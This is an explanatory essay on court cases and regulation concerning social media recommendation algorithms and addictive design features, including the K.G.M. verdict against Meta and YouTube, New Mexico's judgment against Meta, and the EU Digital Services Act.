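In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who had not searched for it, and she accidentally hanged herself attempting the challenge. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect it. The court did not decide whether TikTok was liable for her death. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit had treated recommendations as part of publishing other people's content, so whether Section 230 protects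 them depends partly on where someone sues.

### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The Los Angeles case was the first of its kind to reach a jury. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snapchat were also defendants but settled before the trial. The case was a test case (a "bellwether") for about 2,000 similar lawsuits.

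Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists five features that K.G.M. blamed for her compulsive use: infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), by Judge Carolyn Kuhl, sent the case to trial. Kuhl wrote that Meta could argue to the jury that the content K.G.M. viewed had caused her injuries, but that there was also evidence about the features.

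K.G.M.'s lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. According to one Meta document, the company had to attract "tweens" to succeed with teenagers. According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they had a bad experience. The experiments on engagement and the plaintiff's own account both suggest that people can keep using something they wish they used less.

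The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that they returned often. They don't show what caused K.G.M.'s illness. Meta and Google pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, and said that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury only had to find that the apps were a substantial cause, not the sole one.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found against both companies. It answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). In the first three answers, the jury found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous "when used by a minor in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The other four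 questions concerned Meta's failure to warn users. The form had no separate question about strict liability for a defect, although news reports often described the verdict as a finding that the apps were defective products.

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. CBS News reported that jurors also found "malice, oppression or fraud", which allowed them to add $3 million in punitive damages.

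| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that jurors split 10–2 on the questions about negligence, foreseeability and harm. California requires only nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case. Other juries will hear about different plaintiffs, so they could reach different verdicts even if they see the same internal documents.

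### How much turned on recommendation

K.G.M.'s complaint included recommendation, but a jury instruction quoted by Calvert (2026) in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* barred jurors from holding the companies liable for "recommending any third-party content". Jurors could consider only harm from features of the platforms' design or operation, such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

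This distinction is easier to draw in a jury instruction than in an app. Infinite scroll removes the point at which a user might stop, while the ranking supplies posts the user will probably want to see next. Few people would keep scrolling through posts chosen without regard to their interests. The jury had to separate the effect of infinite scroll from the effect of the posts, but no experiment had measured the two separately for K.G.M.

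Meta made a similar argument after the trial. Varona's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports the company's claim that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. Kuhl rejected this argument on 9 June. She also refused a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Both companies said they would appeal.

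A judge asked to set aside a verdict decides whether the evidence was enough to support it, not whether she would have voted the same way. Her ruling therefore does not mean that she thought the companies had the weaker case on every point. Whether Section 230 should have stopped the case is a separate legal question, which an appeal court can consider afresh.

### The New Mexico verdict and order

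A day before the Los Angeles verdict, the New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

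A second trial, without a jury, considered public nuisance. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had contributed substantially to a mental-health crisis among the state's young people and to their sexual exploitation (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 6 August 2026). He adopted Meta's comparison of its platforms to a factory, with content as the product and harm to children as the pollution. A court can order a factory to stop polluting, but should not close it or take over its production.

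The evidence about what Meta knew was more detailed than the documents reported from Los Angeles. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications "addictive-like". According to an August 2022 presentation, an estimated 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

Some of the evidence was directly about recommendations. In 2019, Meta's staff found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, belonged to teenagers. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee said the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. This resembles YouTube's promotion of innocent videos of children. A system that correctly predicted whom a user would want to contact could introduce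 predators to victims.

Meta could hardly claim after 2019 that such harm was unforeseeable. Judge Biedscheid concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents created the greatest danger of sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta never to recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult not already connected to them.

The order did much less about the feed. Biedscheid accepted that content recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and draw users into "rabbit holes", but he granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms. The table shows how he treated each feature for users under 18.

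| Feature | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults | Banned |
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or during school hours in term time, with some exceptions |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month in total |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change |
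| Ranking and recommendation of content | No change |

He gave two reasons for leaving infinite scroll, autoplay and content recommendations alone. All three affect how the platform presents other people's posts, so forcing Meta to change them could violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. Meta's competitors also use these features, and in a case against Meta alone, a court could damage the company without making the industry safer.

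Biedscheid also called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Arvind Narayanan had testified that Meta could ask users more often what they valued, or measure value over longer periods. Those are sensible goals for engineers, but a judge can't use them to decide when the company has done enough. The 2022 settlement over housing advertisements avoided this problem by setting numerical targets for who saw the ads.

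The 90-hour monthly limit is measurable but generous, since it allows an average of three hours a day. It would affect the heaviest users most. According to testimony, the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would not change what the feed shows users before they reach it.

Meta must also explain "rabbit holing" to new users under 18 and tell them how to reset their recommendations. It must keep its data library open to outside researchers, and university review boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies. That could make independent audits easier, although the order gives researchers no power to change what they find.

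The order requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, on top of the jury's penalty. It applies only in New Mexico and lasts five years. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new measures and planned to appeal.

### How strong was the evidence of harm?

Biedscheid relied partly on Zachary Ward's analysis of a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students. Ward, an expert witness for the state, estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental-health concern would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such problems, but Biedscheid thought they had considered too narrow a range of evidence.

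Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and reviewed the medical literature. But a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether heavy social media use makes teenagers depressed or depression makes them use it more. His estimates also covered social media as a whole, so they do not measure how much harm came from Meta, or from its ranking in particular.

In most civil cases, the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which is less certainty than a scientist might want. The state also did not have to isolate Meta's share of the harm. Citing a California case about lead paint, Biedscheid held that a company is liable if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even if others contributed. He did reduce the fund because other platforms shared responsibility. This is one practical answer to the problem of many hands, though it deals only with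 companies and not with the people inside them.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

Four days after the New Mexico order, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a different group of federal cases, brought by state attorneys general, school districts and others. It decided only that Meta and TikTok had appealed too early, and did not settle whether Section 230 covers a platform's design.

A company can normally appeal only once a case is over. A few rulings can be appealed earlier because they meet three conditions: the ruling finally settles a question, the question is separate from the merits of the case, and an appeal after the trial would come too late to help. Meta said its case qualified because Section 230 gave it immunity from being sued at all. If that were true, a trial would destroy that immunity.

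The three judges held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid a trial, so Meta can raise it again after a final judgment. They also found that the other two conditions were not met, because the lower court had said it might reconsider the question and because answering it required looking closely at the plaintiffs' claims.

The lower court had partly sided with Meta, ruling that Section 230 barred some of the claims about platform features. The Ninth Circuit also dismissed the plaintiffs' appeals against that ruling, leaving it in place.

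Even so, the decision matters a great deal in practice. It let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed (The Next Web, *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*, 2026). Companies that cannot appeal early must usually either settle or hand over internal documents, let executives testify and pay for a trial. A defence that might eventually win on appeal is worth less to them if they must go through all that first.

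### Is a personalised feed speech?

A platform that Section 230 does not protect may still have a First Amendment defense for its feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it uses its own content standards to decide which posts to allow and how to arrange them. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do.

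On 5 August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, addressed a request by Meta, TikTok and YouTube to block parts of a state law known as SB 976. The law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day.

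Davila refused. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform promotes cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. A decision to ban posts about self-harm is different, because it expresses a judgement about what people should see. His ruling was preliminary, so he found only that the companies were unlikely to win.

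A system that only predicts clicks can fairly be described as a mirror of its users' interests. That description fits Facebook's 2018 formula less well, because the points for each kind of response reflected people's judgements about what the feed should promote, even if the company made some of those judgements for commercial reasons. Feeds can also do more than reflect existing interests. X's algorithm, for example, led some users to follow accounts they would not otherwise have followed. A court that looked closely at a working feed would probably find both expression and prediction in it.

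*Anderson* and Davila's ruling also differ on whether recommendations are expression. The Third Circuit denied TikTok Section 230 protection because it considered the recommendations the company's own expression, which strengthens the argument that the First Amendment protects them. Davila rejected the First Amendment argument on the ground that personalisation was not expression, which makes the reasoning in *Anderson* harder to use. Someone who sues over a recommendation may have to overcome both defences.

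Companies that run ranking systems describe a feed as other people's content when they rely on Section 230 and as their own expression when they rely on the First Amendment. Both descriptions can be true, despite the tension between them. A newspaper editor who prints readers' letters did not write them, but still exercises editorial judgment in choosing and arranging them.

### Is design liability content liability in disguise?

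Critics of the Los Angeles verdict think that lawyers have found a way around Section 230 by relabeling complaints about content as complaints about design. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between the two illusory, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* argues that infinite scroll and autoplay harm people only through the posts they deliver, since nobody would get addicted to an endless supply of blank pages.

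Other critics worry about how far this kind of liability would extend. Calvert cites the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who observes that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. In Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, Goldman warns that companies may change their services in ways that hurt communities that depend on them but were not represented in court. Biedscheid himself noted that social media helps members of marginalised groups find support they may not have offline.

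*Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, by the privacy group EPIC, replies that platforms are products and that their makers should answer for harm as the maker of a faulty charger does. The comparison assumes what the critics dispute, which is that a platform can be treated like a product that doesn't deliver speech. Kuhl's pretrial ruling offers a better answer. According to Batt, Kuhl wrote that a company can still be liable for a feature that pushed a user to keep consuming content, even if the content proved harmful.

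The posts do seem necessary for the harm, but that does not mean the claim is about them. A water slide does nothing without water, yet its builder is still responsible for a bend that throws people off. A better test is whether the company could have removed the danger without judging what any post said.

By that standard, the critics' argument is weak for night-time notifications and like counts. It is stronger for infinite scroll and autoplay, which a company can switch off without reviewing any content, but which are also ways of presenting speech. In the two state courts, Kuhl let a jury award damages over these features, while Biedscheid thought an order to change them might be unlawful. An order controls future speech more directly than damages do. That may justify some of the difference, but a company that expects to pay damages for a feature has much the same reason to remove it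 as one under an order.

The argument is strongest for ranking. Suppose someone sued Facebook because its 2018 formula had filled their feed with hostile political posts. The harm would depend on what those posts said, and Facebook could not have prevented it without deciding which kinds of speech to show less often. It could have lowered the weight on all comments without judging any individual post, but its reason would still have been the effect on content.

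US courts have made the most progress on claims about compulsive use and much less on claims about the side effects of ranking itself. Harm to public debate is even harder to bring to court because it affects everyone a little and may not injure any one person enough to sue.

Liability based on foreseeability could also discourage companies from studying their own products. Internal research supplied much of the evidence against Meta in both states, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to do less of it. The "should have known" standard reduces this incentive, because ignorance is no defence if a reasonable company would have looked. Some of the incentive remains, because it is usually harder to prove that a company should have discovered a harm than to show that it recorded one.

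### The EU's duty to look for risks in advance

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires them to look for harm their services may cause. Like Section 230, the act generally protects services that host other people's content, but a service can lose this protection if it knows that something is illegal and does not act promptly.

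Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Each company has to consider how its recommender systems contribute to them. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured, and it covers harm to public debate even if no individual could sue over it.

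Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which can include testing and changing a recommender system. Other articles require a yearly independent audit and at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. People can also seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, but enforcement does not depend on these claims.

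If these rules had applied to Facebook in 2018, the company would have had to assess how its new formula might affect public debate before launching it. An assessment might still have missed how political parties would respond. The duty to reduce known risks would have made more difference. Once Facebook's researchers had traced problems to the formula, the company could not lawfully have rejected an effective remedy just because it reduced engagement.

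The Act also has weaknesses. Companies write their own risk assessments and pay their auditors. Article 35 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so it is at least as vague as the proposals that Biedscheid rejected. A regulator can handle vagueness better than a court because it can question a company repeatedly and adjust its requests as evidence comes in. But this takes time, and companies may not know what the law requires until the Commission has finished a case.

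The Commission's cases can be slow. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design and rabbit-hole effects, and against Facebook and Instagram over similar concerns in May. That December, after Romania's presidential vote, it opened another case about whether TikTok had dealt with the risk of people manipulating its recommendations during elections. In January 2026 it widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's recommender system, including the move to one based on the company's Grok model. It had fined X €120 million the month before, but for breaching other duties, such as giving researchers access to data.

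In February 2026, two years after the first TikTok case began, the Commission made the most direct challenge to a feed's design. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. The New Mexico judge thought he could not order these changes. The Commission could propose them without separating design from content, because Article 34 treats the recommender system itself as a possible source of risk. TikTok rejected the finding, and the Act gives a company the right to see the evidence and reply before any final decision.
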